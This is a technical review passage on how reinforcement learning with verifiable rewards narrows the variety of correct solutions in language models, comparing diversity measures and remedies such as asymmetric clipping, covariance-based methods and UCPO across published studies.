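To count the methods a model uses, someone must decide when two solutions use the same method. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid this judgement with ModeBench, a set of tasks in which the verifier identifies each solution as well as checking it. One task gives the model four integers, such as 18, 82, 91 and 93, and asks for a Python function that returns a factor of each, other than 1 and the number itself. A function could return the smallest factors (2, 2, 7 and 3) or the largest (9, 41, 13 and 31). The verifier counts each of the 32 valid combinations for these integers as a separate solution.

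This rule is objective, but it doesn't count distinct lines of reasoning. Two programs with different logic count as one solution if they return the same numbers, and changing a constant in a program can create a new solution. For the other four tasks, a new solution is a different valid answer in graph colouring and meal planning, and a different route to the answer in Countdown and equation solving.

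Simply counting distinct correct solutions would confuse variety with accuracy. Suppose a model answers correctly 20% of the time and divides its correct answers evenly between two solutions. Eight samples contain 1.14 distinct correct solutions on average. If training raises accuracy to 90% and shifts the split to 95% and 5%, the average rises to 1.31, although the model now strongly favours one solution. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore measure the probability that two correct responses to the same prompt use different solutions:

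$$
\text{PCMD}=1-\sum_c q_c^2,
$$

where $q_c$ is the share of correct responses that use solution $c$. PCMD stands for pairwise correct-mode diversity. In the example, it falls from 0.5 to 0.095.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three objectives, GRPO, its variant Dr. GRPO, and MaxRL, on five tasks with five random seeds. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of objective and task. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python prompts in more than one way, compared with as few as 22 after Dr. GRPO. The matched Dr. GRPO and MaxRL runs used each group of rollouts for a single update, so the clip cannot explain their loss of variety. However, the average PCMD includes only prompts with at least two correct responses, and some of the measured fall could come from training changing which prompts qualify.

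More sampling does not necessarily reveal the missing solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew eight responses from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, for each of 128 harder graph-colouring problems. All 1,024 responses were correct, but 95.1% of the pairs for the same problem gave the same colouring. In a larger test, 512 responses per Python problem produced on average between one and four different solutions, out of several hundred possible. High accuracy can therefore accompany very little variety, but the study can't establish that RLVR caused this because it had no matched version of the model from before reinforcement learning.

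### Where solutions disappear in Countdown

A solution could be missing from a model's outputs because the model no longer tries it, or because it tries and fails. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) separates these cases with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, both $4\times7-(9-5)$ and $4\times9-5-7$ give 24. A program can list every valid expression, so Zhou and Li know which solutions are missing from the model's outputs.

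They group solutions by the first number and operator, and call each group an entrance family. Both expressions above belong to the family that opens with "4 ×". The chance of solving a problem through family $b$ is

$$
P(\text{solve through }b)=P(\text{start }b)\times P(\text{finish}\mid\text{start }b).
$$

They call these two factors access and execution. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and studied public checkpoints saved during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Coverage in the table is the average share of a problem's valid expressions that appeared in 320 samples. Expressions that differ only in the order of addition or multiplication count as the same.

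| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Coverage of valid solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

In the PPO run, coverage fell by 67% between steps 50 and 275. Zhou and Li start the comparison at step 50 because the untrained model rarely followed the required format. Training therefore raised coverage before reducing it, and the final model still covered slightly more solutions than the untrained one.

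Coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6% even among the 58 problems that the PPO model solved at both step 50 and step 275, so the fall is not just a loss of difficult problems. The model solved another 33 problems at step 50 but none of them at step 275, even with 2,048 samples per problem. The later model gave no readable final answer to those 33 problems in its 320 standard samples, so formatting failures may explain part of that loss.

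Zhou and Li measured where solutions lose probability by calculating the probability that two PPO checkpoints gave to each token in 1,530 valid solutions written by the program. Between steps 25 and 275, log-probability fell by 4.50 nats per token before the first operator (making a token about 90 times less likely) and by 0.28 nats per token from that operator onward (about 1.3 times less likely). In the GRPO run, the falls were 8.08 and 0.71 nats per token.

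Comparing the fall in entropy per token exaggerates the difference between the opening and the rest of the solution, because the opening is only about two tokens long. Over a whole solution in the PPO run, entropy fell by 8.50 nats in the opening and 3.06 nats in the rest, so the opening accounts for about 74% of the total fall.

Some of the fall in log-probability after step 25 of the GRPO run may also reflect a preference for other wording instead of other first numbers. At step 25, opening tokens already had an average log-probability of −6.84, or a probability of about 0.001, whereas an even choice among four numbers would give −1.39. The program's text was evidently unlike what the model normally wrote.

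### Solutions the model can still finish

Zhou and Li got more direct evidence by giving the model a short opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and letting it continue. They counted a success only if the final expression was correct and belonged to the intended family.

| Text supplied to the PPO model | Step 50 | Step 275 |
|---|---|---|
| No opening | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| First number and operator | 11.3% | 21.2% |
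| Completed first calculation | 10.2% | 27.6% |

At step 275, supplying an opening raised success from 1.8% to 21.2%. Part of this increase is automatic, because without a supplied opening the model must also choose the intended family. The change between checkpoints is more informative. On 359 matched families, success from a supplied opening rose by 10.7 percentage points during training, while the range of openings the model chose itself narrowed. Success from a supplied opening also rose in the GRPO run, from 13.1% to 18.8%.

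Zhou and Li also examined 28 families that the PPO model had used at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. When given the opening, the model finished 47.5% of these attempts at step 50 and 52.9% at step 275, compared with about 11.5% if the remaining steps were chosen at random. The confidence interval for the change includes zero, so the improvement is uncertain, but there is no sign that the model lost this ability.

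The result does not extend to every unused family. In a separate pool of problems, Zhou and Li tested 276 families that the late model never started, including some it may never have used earlier. Given the opening, the model finished only 8.7% of attempts. Training can therefore leave the model able to finish solutions it once used, but other missing solutions remain hard even with this help.

A supplied opening can also lower overall accuracy. At step 450, the GRPO model reached a correct answer in 43.4% of attempts without an opening and 35.4% with one. The model followed the required format less often when given an opening, which may explain some of the difference.

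The narrower choice of openings did contribute to the gain in accuracy. Zhou and Li estimate that changes in which families the PPO model started account for 34.5% of the gain between steps 50 and 275. They attribute the other 65.5% to better execution, meaning that the model finished calculations more reliably.

### Combining early and late checkpoints

If the early model still contains useful variety, combining it with the late model might restore some of that variety. Zhou and Li tested several ways of combining them on 100 held-out problems, with 64 samples per problem.

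| Change to the step-275 PPO model | Pass@1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Ask for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Force a different first operator | 28.6% | 10.4% |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Average layers 20–28 with step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Take half the samples from step 50 | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Averaging the weights in layers 20 to 28 raised coverage by 4.1 points, with a confidence interval from 2.0 to 6.9. Pass@1 also rose. That rise could be noise, but there is no sign that the extra coverage reduced accuracy. Taking half the samples from the early model recovered more solutions but greatly reduced accuracy.

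Zhou and Li interpret the interpolation result as making unused ways of starting a solution available again. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the averaged layers affect every token, not only those in the opening. Forcing a different operator changed the opening without increasing coverage, which suggests that the model also needs a suitable first number or calculation to continue from.

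### Openings in longer problems

No program can list every way to solve an ordinary mathematics problem, so Zhou and Li use the first calculation in a response as a rough substitute for the opening. They compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training with SimpleRL, a public RLVR recipe, on six benchmarks. The entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 41% in the 14-billion-parameter model. Average pass@64 barely changed. It rose from 75.4% to 76.0% in the smaller model and stayed at 77.4% in the larger one.

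One GSM8K problem shows how this can happen. A baker makes 15 more cookies than planned, drops 5, and ends up with 110. The question asks for last year's total, which was half the planned number. The starting model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct responses. The trained model never did so in 64 attempts and used the same algebraic equation in 53 of them. Both models had a perfect pass@64 on the problem, so the loss of this approach did not affect the score.

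Zhou and Li then had the trained model continue from first calculations that the starting model had used but the trained model had not produced in 64 samples. It reached a correct answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500, close to its rates across all supplied calculations. This is weaker evidence than the Countdown result, because a first calculation does not commit the model to one method for the rest of a long solution.

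The narrowing also varies between training pipelines. In OLMo-3 7B, an open model already fine-tuned in two other stages, RLVR raised average pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, while first-calculation entropy fell by only about 10%. The two pipelines use different models, data and training stages, so the comparison doesn't show which difference preserved variety.

### The dispute over pass@k

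Yue and colleagues took the fall in pass@256 as evidence that RLVR does not extend a model's reasoning beyond what the starting model can do. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that this conclusion doesn't follow. A trained model may solve some new problems while losing the ability to solve a larger number that the starting model could solve, and pass@256 shows only the net change. They blame the losses on continued training on problems the model can already solve.

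Their argument starts with how pass@k responds to a change in a problem's success rate $p$:

$$
\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}.
$$

If one of eight rollouts is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the estimated pass@256 is $1-(7/8)^{256}$, or almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can hardly improve its pass@256, and it can also concentrate probability on the correct solutions that appear most often. Yuan and colleagues call this overtraining with respect to pass@256.

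They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs. During the run, the share of problems with at least seven of eight rollouts correct rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. The table gives averages over two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

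The last 15 epochs added almost nothing to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by 4.6 points. Similarly, the first 150 steps of Yue and colleagues' run produced 82% of the gain in held-out pass@1 but only 15% of the loss in pass@256. Long training schedules therefore explain part of the lost coverage, but not all of it, because Yuan and colleagues' model had already lost 4.5 points of pass@256 after five epochs, while pass@1 was still rising.

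Stopping training early lowers pass@1 in some settings. With W-RF, a method that gives less weight to correct responses, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 from 73.7% to 77.4% on OlympiadBench and from 77.9% to 79.4% on MinervaMath, but lowered pass@1 by 2.2 and 2.9 points, respectively.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the earlier losses to the same cause at the level of individual problems. Even in the first epoch, most updates involve problems with at least one correct rollout, and they say these updates cannot expand what the model can solve. That claim applies only to the problem being trained on. They measure the losses on held-out benchmarks, so updates on one problem clearly affect others, and some of those effects could be helpful.

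To test the claim, they restricted updates to problems with a particular number of correct rollouts. Training only on problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more correct rollouts tended to lower it, and the drop was larger at higher success rates. This supports their account, but the kind of update also changed with the success rate. Their rewards are +1 and −1, without group normalisation, so a group with no correct rollouts only makes failed ones less likely, while a group with eight correct rollouts only reinforces correct ones. Jin and colleagues found that training only on tokens with zero or negative advantage kept entropy high and raised pass@64 relative to ordinary GRPO. Comparing updates on failed rollouts alone, from problems with different success rates, would separate the effect of difficulty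 from the effect of negative updates.

Yuan and colleagues also tracked problems that the starting model failed in all 256 samples. Some of these became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolved. Sampling noise, which they analyse separately, can cause some of the changes in both directions. Even without training, a problem that the model solves 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of yielding no correct answer in 256 samples and a 23% chance of yielding at least one in another 256.

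The Countdown results show less sign of new solutions late in training. At step 275, the PPO model solved no problem that it had missed at step 50, with 320 samples at each checkpoint. Many problems had become solvable before step 50, when the model was still learning the required format. An increase in pass@k can therefore come from better formatting as well as better reasoning. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a similar effect in mathematics, where the starting model scored higher on every benchmark when a correct answer was accepted in any box in the response rather than only in a particular position.

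## Interventions and what they show about the cause

Remedies for entropy collapse can also help identify its cause. If changing one part of training restores diversity while the rest stays fixed, that part probably contributed to the decline in diversity. This inference is strongest when the remedy removes something from the standard training method. It fails when the remedy adds something to counteract the decline, because the addition can work whatever the cause. For example, Zhou and Li recovered missing Countdown solutions by averaging weights from late in training with earlier ones, but this doesn't show that a lack of averaging caused the solutions to disappear.

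Removing a cause of entropy decline can slow or stop the decline. If entropy then rises above its starting level, something is also pushing it up.

### Raising the upper clip

*DAPO*, from March 2025, keeps $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.2 and raises $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28. A positive-advantage token sampled at probability 0.01 can then reach 0.0128, instead of 0.012, before its gradient becomes zero.

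Jin and colleagues compared clipping settings and found that raising the upper limit made entropy rise above its starting level and end at 0.539, while removing both clips left it at 0.067. The most likely reason for the difference is that the lower clip still protects rare tokens when the upper limit is raised, and the upper clip now counteracts it less. Asymmetric clipping therefore removes the upper clip's contribution to entropy loss and also offsets losses from other causes. Its success shows that clipping can control entropy, but not that clipping caused most of the collapse.

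The effect on accuracy varies. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a summary that Cui and colleagues wrote for the verl training library, compares asymmetric clipping with GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks. Asymmetric clipping raised the average from 38.6 to 38.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8 to 47.2 for Qwen2.5-32B. The larger model gained 13.8 points on the 2024 AIME but lost 7 on MATH500.

Later reports found that entropy can keep rising. Petrenko and colleagues compared symmetric limits of 0.2 with DAPO's limits and recorded the change in entropy up to each run's best-scoring checkpoint. The scores are the percentage of AppWorld's standard test tasks completed, or the average score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

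| Model and task | Symmetric: entropy | Symmetric: score | Asymmetric: entropy | Asymmetric: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, AppWorld | −53% | 40 | +40% | 51 |
| Qwen-3-32B, AppWorld | −60% | 66 | +298% | 73 |
| Qwen-3-8B, mathematics | −47% | 38.5 | +158% | 37.5 |
| Qwen-3-32B, mathematics | +40% | 43.5 | +519% | 37.0 |

The AppWorld rows isolate the effect of the clip better than the mathematics rows do. The symmetric runs on AppWorld used LOOP, which differs from this version of DAPO only in the clip, while those on mathematics used GRPO, which also scales its advantages differently. In the last row, entropy rose from about 0.14 to 0.90 under DAPO, or from about 1.2 to 2.4 effective options per token. Entropy had not collapsed under GRPO in that setting, so DAPO had no collapse to correct, and its accuracy was 6.5 points lower.

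### Holding back high-covariance tokens

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov test the reward explanation more directly. Both use the covariance score that Cui and colleagues assign to each token. The score is high when a likely token has a high advantage or an unlikely token has a low one, and either update sharpens the distribution. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from some high-scoring tokens, while KL-Cov keeps the gradient and adds a KL penalty on those tokens.

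According to verl, with the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 38.6, Clip-Cov 40.4 and KL-Cov 40.6. With the 32-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 45.8, Clip-Cov 50.3 and KL-Cov 52.2. Once GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high.

Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and added a control that removes the gradient from a small random subset of positive-advantage tokens. The second run below made one update per batch, and the others made four. The last column averages scores on a coding benchmark and an instruction-following benchmark, neither of which the training data covered.

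| Training | Final entropy | Mean@64, mathematics | Pass@64, mathematics | Pass@64, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 52.5 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 53.2 |
| Random positive tokens dropped | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 | 51.9 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 51.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 51.6 |
| Entropy bonus, threshold 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1 | 72.1 | 51.0 |
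| Positive-Advantage Reweighting, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 50.0 |

Clip-Cov raised entropy far more than random dropping did, which suggests that the choice of tokens matters. But random dropping also tripled final entropy and raised pass@64 by 1.9 points, compared with 4.6 for Clip-Cov. Part of Clip-Cov's benefit may therefore come from weakening some updates, regardless of which tokens they affect. A stricter control would drop the same number of tokens as Clip-Cov, with the same mix of positive and negative advantages.

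Making one update per batch gave the same pass@64 as KL-Cov without singling out any tokens, so KL-Cov's success can't rule out a cause involving repeated updates. This result is still consistent with the reward explanation, since repeated updates could amplify the reward's effect.

Restoring token entropy to a given level does not guarantee a given level of coverage. Four of the remedies finished with entropy between 0.187 and 0.209, but their pass@64 ranged from 72.1 to 75.8. One extra AIME problem adds 0.67 points to this average, so the smaller differences mean little. On the other tasks, all five remedies had higher entropy than GRPO but slightly lower pass@64, and all scored below the starting model's 55.3.

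### Changing the weight of successes

Positive-Advantage Reweighting multiplies the loss on positive-advantage tokens by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Jin and colleagues tried three ways of setting it:

- The stage-based version keeps $\lambda$ at 0 for the first half of training, then raises it steadily to 1.
- The epoch-wise version raises $\lambda$ from 0 in the first epoch to 1 in the last.
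- The entropy-guided version starts at 0, then adds 0.05 at each step when entropy is at or above 0.2 and subtracts 0.05 when it is below.

In the first two versions, entropy rose early and then declined as the successes regained their weight. Entropy finished at 0.330 in the stage-based run and 0.052 in the epoch-wise run, with pass@64 at 72.0 and 72.1. A reversal within a run is better evidence than a comparison of two finished models, because only $\lambda$ and the stage of training change. However, both schedules end with ordinary GRPO, so they may only postpone the collapse.

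The entropy-guided version had the best average accuracy of the remedies that Jin and colleagues compared, and its entropy stayed near the target of 0.2. Its controller reaches that target by adjusting $\lambda$, the weight on successes, but it could do the same with any setting that reliably moves entropy in one direction. The result shows that the weight on successes affects entropy, but not whether the successes themselves or the upper clip caused the collapse. The upper clip acts only on positive-advantage tokens, so lowering $\lambda$ weakens both together.

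### Balancing the entropy flow

*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, from May 2026, includes a removal experiment and a remedy. Both used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and batches of 256 responses. The experiment compared ordinary GRPO, which made eight updates per batch, with a strict on-policy version that made only one. Making a single update removed both the effect of clipping and the reuse of old rollouts.

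Entropy collapsed in both versions, from about 0.25 to nearly zero, with most of the fall in the first 50 steps. A deep collapse can therefore happen without clipping or old rollouts. The strict version's learning rate was 2.83 times as high, which could have sped up its decline. Jin and colleagues saw a milder fall, to 0.118, with one update per batch, but they used 4,096 responses for each update. Noise from the smaller batches might explain some of the difference, though neither study tested this.

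The remedy, OPEFO, estimates how each sampled token's update will change entropy. For a token with probability $\pi_t$ and advantage $A_t$, the estimate is

$$
\Delta\mathcal H_t\approx-\eta A_t(1-\pi_t)^2\big(\log\pi_t+\mathcal H\big).
$$

The trainer adds up the expected increases in a batch to get $I$ and the sizes of the expected decreases to get $D$. It then computes

$$
\lambda=\frac{D-I}{D+I},
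$$

multiplies the entropy-raising updates by $1+\lambda$, and multiplies the entropy-lowering ones by $1-\lambda$. If $D=3$ and $I=1$, then $\lambda=0.5$ and both totals become 1.5.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy, six benchmarks | Average pass@32, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates | 45.5 | 71.1 |
| GRPO, one update | 50.1 | 72.7 |
| Fixed entropy bonus | 47.8 | 66.6 |
| Asymmetric clipping | 49.8 | 70.7 |
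| OPEFO | 52.4 | 73.9 |

OPEFO kept entropy stable, but it would do so whatever made $D$ larger than $I$, so this result doesn't identify a cause. It is still evidence about the covariance theory, because OPEFO sets $\lambda$ from predicted changes in entropy without checking them against the changes that follow. If those predictions were badly wrong on average, entropy should have drifted. Jin and colleagues had found that covariance barely predicted the change in entropy from one step to the next, and they suspected that the AdamW optimizer was the reason, but OPEFO also trains with AdamW. The first-order formula may therefore describe the long-run direction of training well even though it predicts single steps poorly.

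The accuracy results are less secure. The study chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on the same benchmarks that it reports. On the 2024 AIME, the fixed entropy bonus scored 46.9 at pass@8 but 43.9 at pass@16. Pass@16 cannot be lower than pass@8 if both figures come from the same samples, so gaps of two or three points on that test may be noise.

The ablation is also inconsistent with the main results. The average $\lambda$ during training was about 0.001, and a run with $\lambda$ fixed at that value scored 49.8. The ablation compares this with a strict on-policy baseline of 45.5, but the main results list 45.5 for ordinary GRPO and 50.1 for the strict on-policy version. Compared with 50.1, the fixed correction had no benefit.

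In two of the rows, higher entropy also did not come with better coverage. With the fixed entropy bonus, entropy surged after about 400 steps, and pass@32 was the lowest. Entropy collapsed under strict on-policy GRPO, but pass@32 was still higher than with asymmetric clipping, which partly prevented the collapse.

### Steering entropy back to its starting level

Petrenko and colleagues proposed two more controllers in March 2026. Regulated Entropy Policy Optimization (REPO) changes the advantage of token $a$ in context $s$ to

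$$
A_{\text{REPO}}(s,a)=A(s,a)-\beta_s\Big(\log\pi(a\mid s)-\mathbb E_{b\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(b\mid s)\big]\Big).
$$

A positive $\beta_s$ raises the advantage of unlikely tokens and lowers that of likely ones. To first order, this always adds to entropy, and Petrenko and colleagues show that it is equivalent to an entropy bonus. REPO is thus designed to counteract entropy loss. It is more practical than an exact bonus because it needs only the sampled token's probability, not the probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

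The version they tested, REPO-R, scales the correction by the size of the advantage. At its strongest setting, a token with probability 0.01 gets 23% more credit if it is correct and 23% less blame if it is wrong, while the credit or blame for a token with probability 0.9 hardly changes. The controller doubles the correction when entropy is below its initial value and halves it when entropy is above that value. It can also reverse the correction's sign.

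ADAPO applies the same idea to DAPO's upper clip. It starts $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ at 0.28, raises it by 5% when entropy is too low, and lowers it by 5% when entropy is too high, keeping it between 0.2 and 0.32. The table gives AppWorld scores on the standard test set, averaged over three runs, with the change in entropy at the chosen checkpoints.

| Algorithm | Qwen-3-8B: score | Qwen-3-8B: entropy | Qwen-3-32B: score | Qwen-3-32B: entropy |
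|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46 | −64% | 67 | −57% |
| GRPO with adaptive entropy bonus | 48 | −6% | 71 | +27% |
| REPO-R | 49 | −9% | 73 | +7% |
| ADAPO | 53 | −2% | 78 | +102% |
| RLOO | 53 | +4% | 77 | −36% |

REPO-R and the entropy bonus performed similarly, as expected, since they are nearly equivalent. ADAPO improved on fixed asymmetric clipping, which scored 51 and 73, but entropy still doubled in the larger model. RLOO, which makes one update per batch and has no entropy control, did about as well as ADAPO, so removing the repeated updates worked about as well on this task as compensating for them.

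The remedies gave little or no benefit where entropy had not collapsed. On mathematics with Qwen-3-32B, GRPO's entropy was 40% above its starting level. GRPO scored 51 and 36 on the two AIME tests, compared with 49 and 35 for REPO-R and 46 and 34 for ADAPO. With Qwen 2.5 32B on AppWorld, entropy did not fall rapidly under LOOP, which scored 75, compared with 74 for DAPO and 73 for ADAPO. This pattern is consistent with the remedies working by preventing collapse, although the tasks and models also differ in other ways.

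Petrenko and colleagues also found that checkpoints with higher cumulative entropy had higher test accuracy. Part of this correlation arises because cumulative entropy can only grow as training continues, and accuracy usually grows too. Comparing runs at the same training step would remove this problem.

Petrenko and colleagues tested whether a narrowed model can still learn something new. They trained Qwen-3-8B on mathematics, took the best checkpoint, and continued training it on AppWorld. They also trained in the reverse order. In both orders, averaged over three seeds, the GRPO models learned poorly in the second stage, while the DAPO models and especially the REPO-R models kept exploring and improved more. They attribute the difference to the entropy each model had left.

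However, if each model kept its original algorithm in the second stage, the result mixes the effect of lost entropy with the effect of the algorithm. GRPO also scored lower than DAPO and REPO-R on AppWorld when training started from the original Qwen-3-8B, so some of its second-stage deficit could come from the algorithm itself. Training all the first-stage checkpoints with the same algorithm would isolate the effect of lost entropy.

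### Dividing credit among correct answers

The remedies so far act on tokens. Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), the method of Lochab and colleagues, acts on complete responses. If $Z$ is the probability of a correct response, $q$ is the policy's distribution among correct responses, and $u$ is the uniform distribution over them, the objective for one prompt is

$$
\log Z-\tau\,D_{\text{KL}}(u\,\|\,q).
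$$

The first term rewards correctness, and the second penalises uneven use of correct responses. For any positive $\tau$, the unique best policy spreads all its probability equally over the correct responses. One argument for this target is robustness. If a change in conditions rules out one of four correct answers, a uniform policy still succeeds 75% of the time, whereas a policy that always gives the same answer may fail every time.

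In practice, the trainer leaves the total advantage of a group's $n$ correct rollouts unchanged and divides it differently. Rollout $i$ receives the share

$$
w_i=\frac{1-\tau}{n}+\tau\,\frac{1/\pi(y_i)}{\sum_{j}1/\pi(y_j)}.
$$

In the earlier group of eight, answer A has probability 0.5 and appears four times, while answer B has probability 0.1 and appears once. GRPO raises the logits of A and B by $3.10\eta$ and $0.77\eta$, respectively. With $\tau=0.5$, they rise by $2.41\eta$ and $1.46\eta$.

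In this simplified model with separate logits, answer A still gains on answer B under practical UCPO, but more slowly. If both answers have enough samples, the reweighting multiplies the average drift by about $1-\tau$, so it doesn't reverse the drift when $\tau$ is below 1. The exact gradient of UCPO's stated objective would undo the collapse by moving the policy towards an even split once accuracy exceeds $1-\tau$. In practice, GRPO's advantages add up to zero, which cancels the part of the gradient that would pull A down. When every rollout in a group is correct, the advantages are all zero, so the update does nothing to restore B.

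Lochab and colleagues compared UCPO with GRPO and several other remedies on five mathematics benchmarks. Each cell gives average pass@1, then average pass@64. FGRPO gives less weight to prompts the model already solves often.

| Method | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Equation diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 / 74.8 | 47.4 / 79.7 | 34.1 / 68.4 | 0.182 |
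| KL-Cov | 41.1 / 74.0 | 48.8 / 81.7 | 31.6 / 70.3 | 0.174 |
| Entropy bonus | 41.6 / 75.0 | 48.0 / 81.7 | 31.4 / 69.0 | 0.154 |
| FGRPO | 39.1 / 77.4 | 46.7 / 81.2 | 31.8 / 71.6 | 0.184 |
| UCPO | 39.7 / 78.3 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 33.9 / 73.2 | 0.215 |

UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO. Pass@1 was almost unchanged in the two larger models but fell by 2 points in the smallest. UCPO does not change the total credit for correct rollouts, so this is a fairly clean test, and it suggests that how an update divides credit among correct responses affects coverage. Without the starting models' scores, it is unclear whether UCPO preserved their full coverage or only lost less of it than GRPO did.

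Pass@64 alone does not show that UCPO's gain came from a more even spread among correct answers. FGRPO recovered 41% to 74% of that gain by reweighting whole prompts, which fits Yuan and colleagues' argument that training too long on solved problems reduces coverage.

Equation diversity distinguishes the two methods better. It is the fraction of mathematical expressions in a correct response that don't appear in the other correct responses to the same prompt. UCPO raised it by 18%, while FGRPO barely changed it. KL-Cov and the entropy bonus lowered it, so methods designed to keep entropy high don't necessarily keep correct solutions varied.

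The measure may favour UCPO because it counts unusual notation as new equations, and UCPO's weights can reward unusual notation. The theory treats responses with the same strategy as one answer, but the weights use the probability of each complete text. If one correct response is 10 nats less likely than the others, it gets almost the whole share controlled by $\tau$, even if it uses the same method in unusual notation or at greater length. Sorting the responses by method, as Yu and colleagues did, would show how much of the gain comes from a greater variety of methods.

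The entropy bonus helps test objective indifference, the idea that collapse occurs because the reward is the same for all correct answers. Lochab and colleagues prove that a small enough bonus also makes the uniform-correct policy the unique optimum. If indifference were the only problem, the bonus should have helped about as much as UCPO, but it raised pass@64 by only 0.2 to 2.1 points.

However, the proof has a gap. With a bonus of weight $\alpha$, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{R/\alpha}$, so wrong responses always keep some probability. At $\alpha=0.1$, each correct response is 22,026 times as likely as each wrong one, but a language model can write far more wrong responses than correct ones. The bonus can therefore spread probability mainly over wrong responses, as Lochab and colleagues warn. Breaking the indifference helps only if the new preference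 applies among correct answers.

### Answers the trainer never samples

UCPO can't give credit to a response that is missing from the group. An answer with probability 0.01 appears in only 8% of groups of eight. Reweighting makes those few appearances count for more, but it does nothing for the answer in the other 92%. The improvement in pass@64 shows that a trainer can preserve useful coverage among the answers it still samples, but not how much coverage is lost among answers too rare to be reinforced.

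Replay would test the threshold more directly. A trainer could store correct responses from early in training and train on them again after they stop appearing in new rollouts. A control run would need to replay common correct responses equally often, because any replay adds training on successes. If coverage recovered only when the rare responses were replayed, missing samples would be a likely cause. Li, Zhou and colleagues did something similar by using stored answers with forward KL, but their method also removed easy problems from reinforcement learning.

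The table compares each remedy with the baseline in the same study. The two figures separated by "to" are the baseline's and the remedy's.

| Intervention | Study | Part changed | Token entropy | Pass@k or solution diversity | Explanation supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric clipping | Jin and colleagues | Upper clip limit | 0.018 to 0.539 | Pass@64: 71.3 to 73.8 | Clipping affects entropy, but the remedy also offsets other causes |
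| Clip-Cov | Jin and colleagues | Gradients of high-covariance tokens | 0.018 to 0.209 | Pass@64: 71.3 to 75.8 | Reward, weakened by the random control |
| KL-Cov | Jin and colleagues | Penalty on high-covariance tokens | 0.018 to 0.197 | Pass@64: 71.3 to 74.4 | Reward, though one update per batch gives the same pass@64 |
| Positive-Advantage Reweighting | Jin and colleagues | Weight of successful tokens | 0.018 to 0.187 | Pass@64: 71.3 to 73.2 | Reward or upper clip, not separated |
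| One update per batch | *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* | Old rollouts and clipping removed | Near zero in both | Pass@32: 71.1 to 72.7 | A cause other than clipping |
| OPEFO | The same | Balance of token updates | Near zero to stable | Pass@32: 72.7 to 73.9 | Covariance formula, but not a particular cause |
| REPO-R, Qwen-3-8B on AppWorld | Petrenko and colleagues | Advantage of unlikely tokens | −64% to −9% | Not reported | None in particular |
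| ADAPO, Qwen-3-8B on AppWorld | Petrenko and colleagues | Upper clip limit, adjusted during training | +40% to −2% | Not reported | Clipping affects entropy |
| UCPO | Lochab and colleagues | Credit among correct responses | Not reported | Pass@64: up 3.5 to 4.8 points; equation diversity: 0.182 to 0.215 | Drift towards frequent correct answers |

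## What samples from a narrowed model can and cannot show

Researchers often have only the finished version of a model and can't retrain it with a different clipping range or reward. Instead, they run the same prompt many times and count how often each behaviour appears. If training has narrowed the model, these counts can mislead them into thinking that training removed a behaviour that never appears, or that the reward taught one that almost always appears.

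### Rarer or gone

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of responses, the chance that $n$ independent samples all miss it is $(1-p)^n$.

| True rate | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
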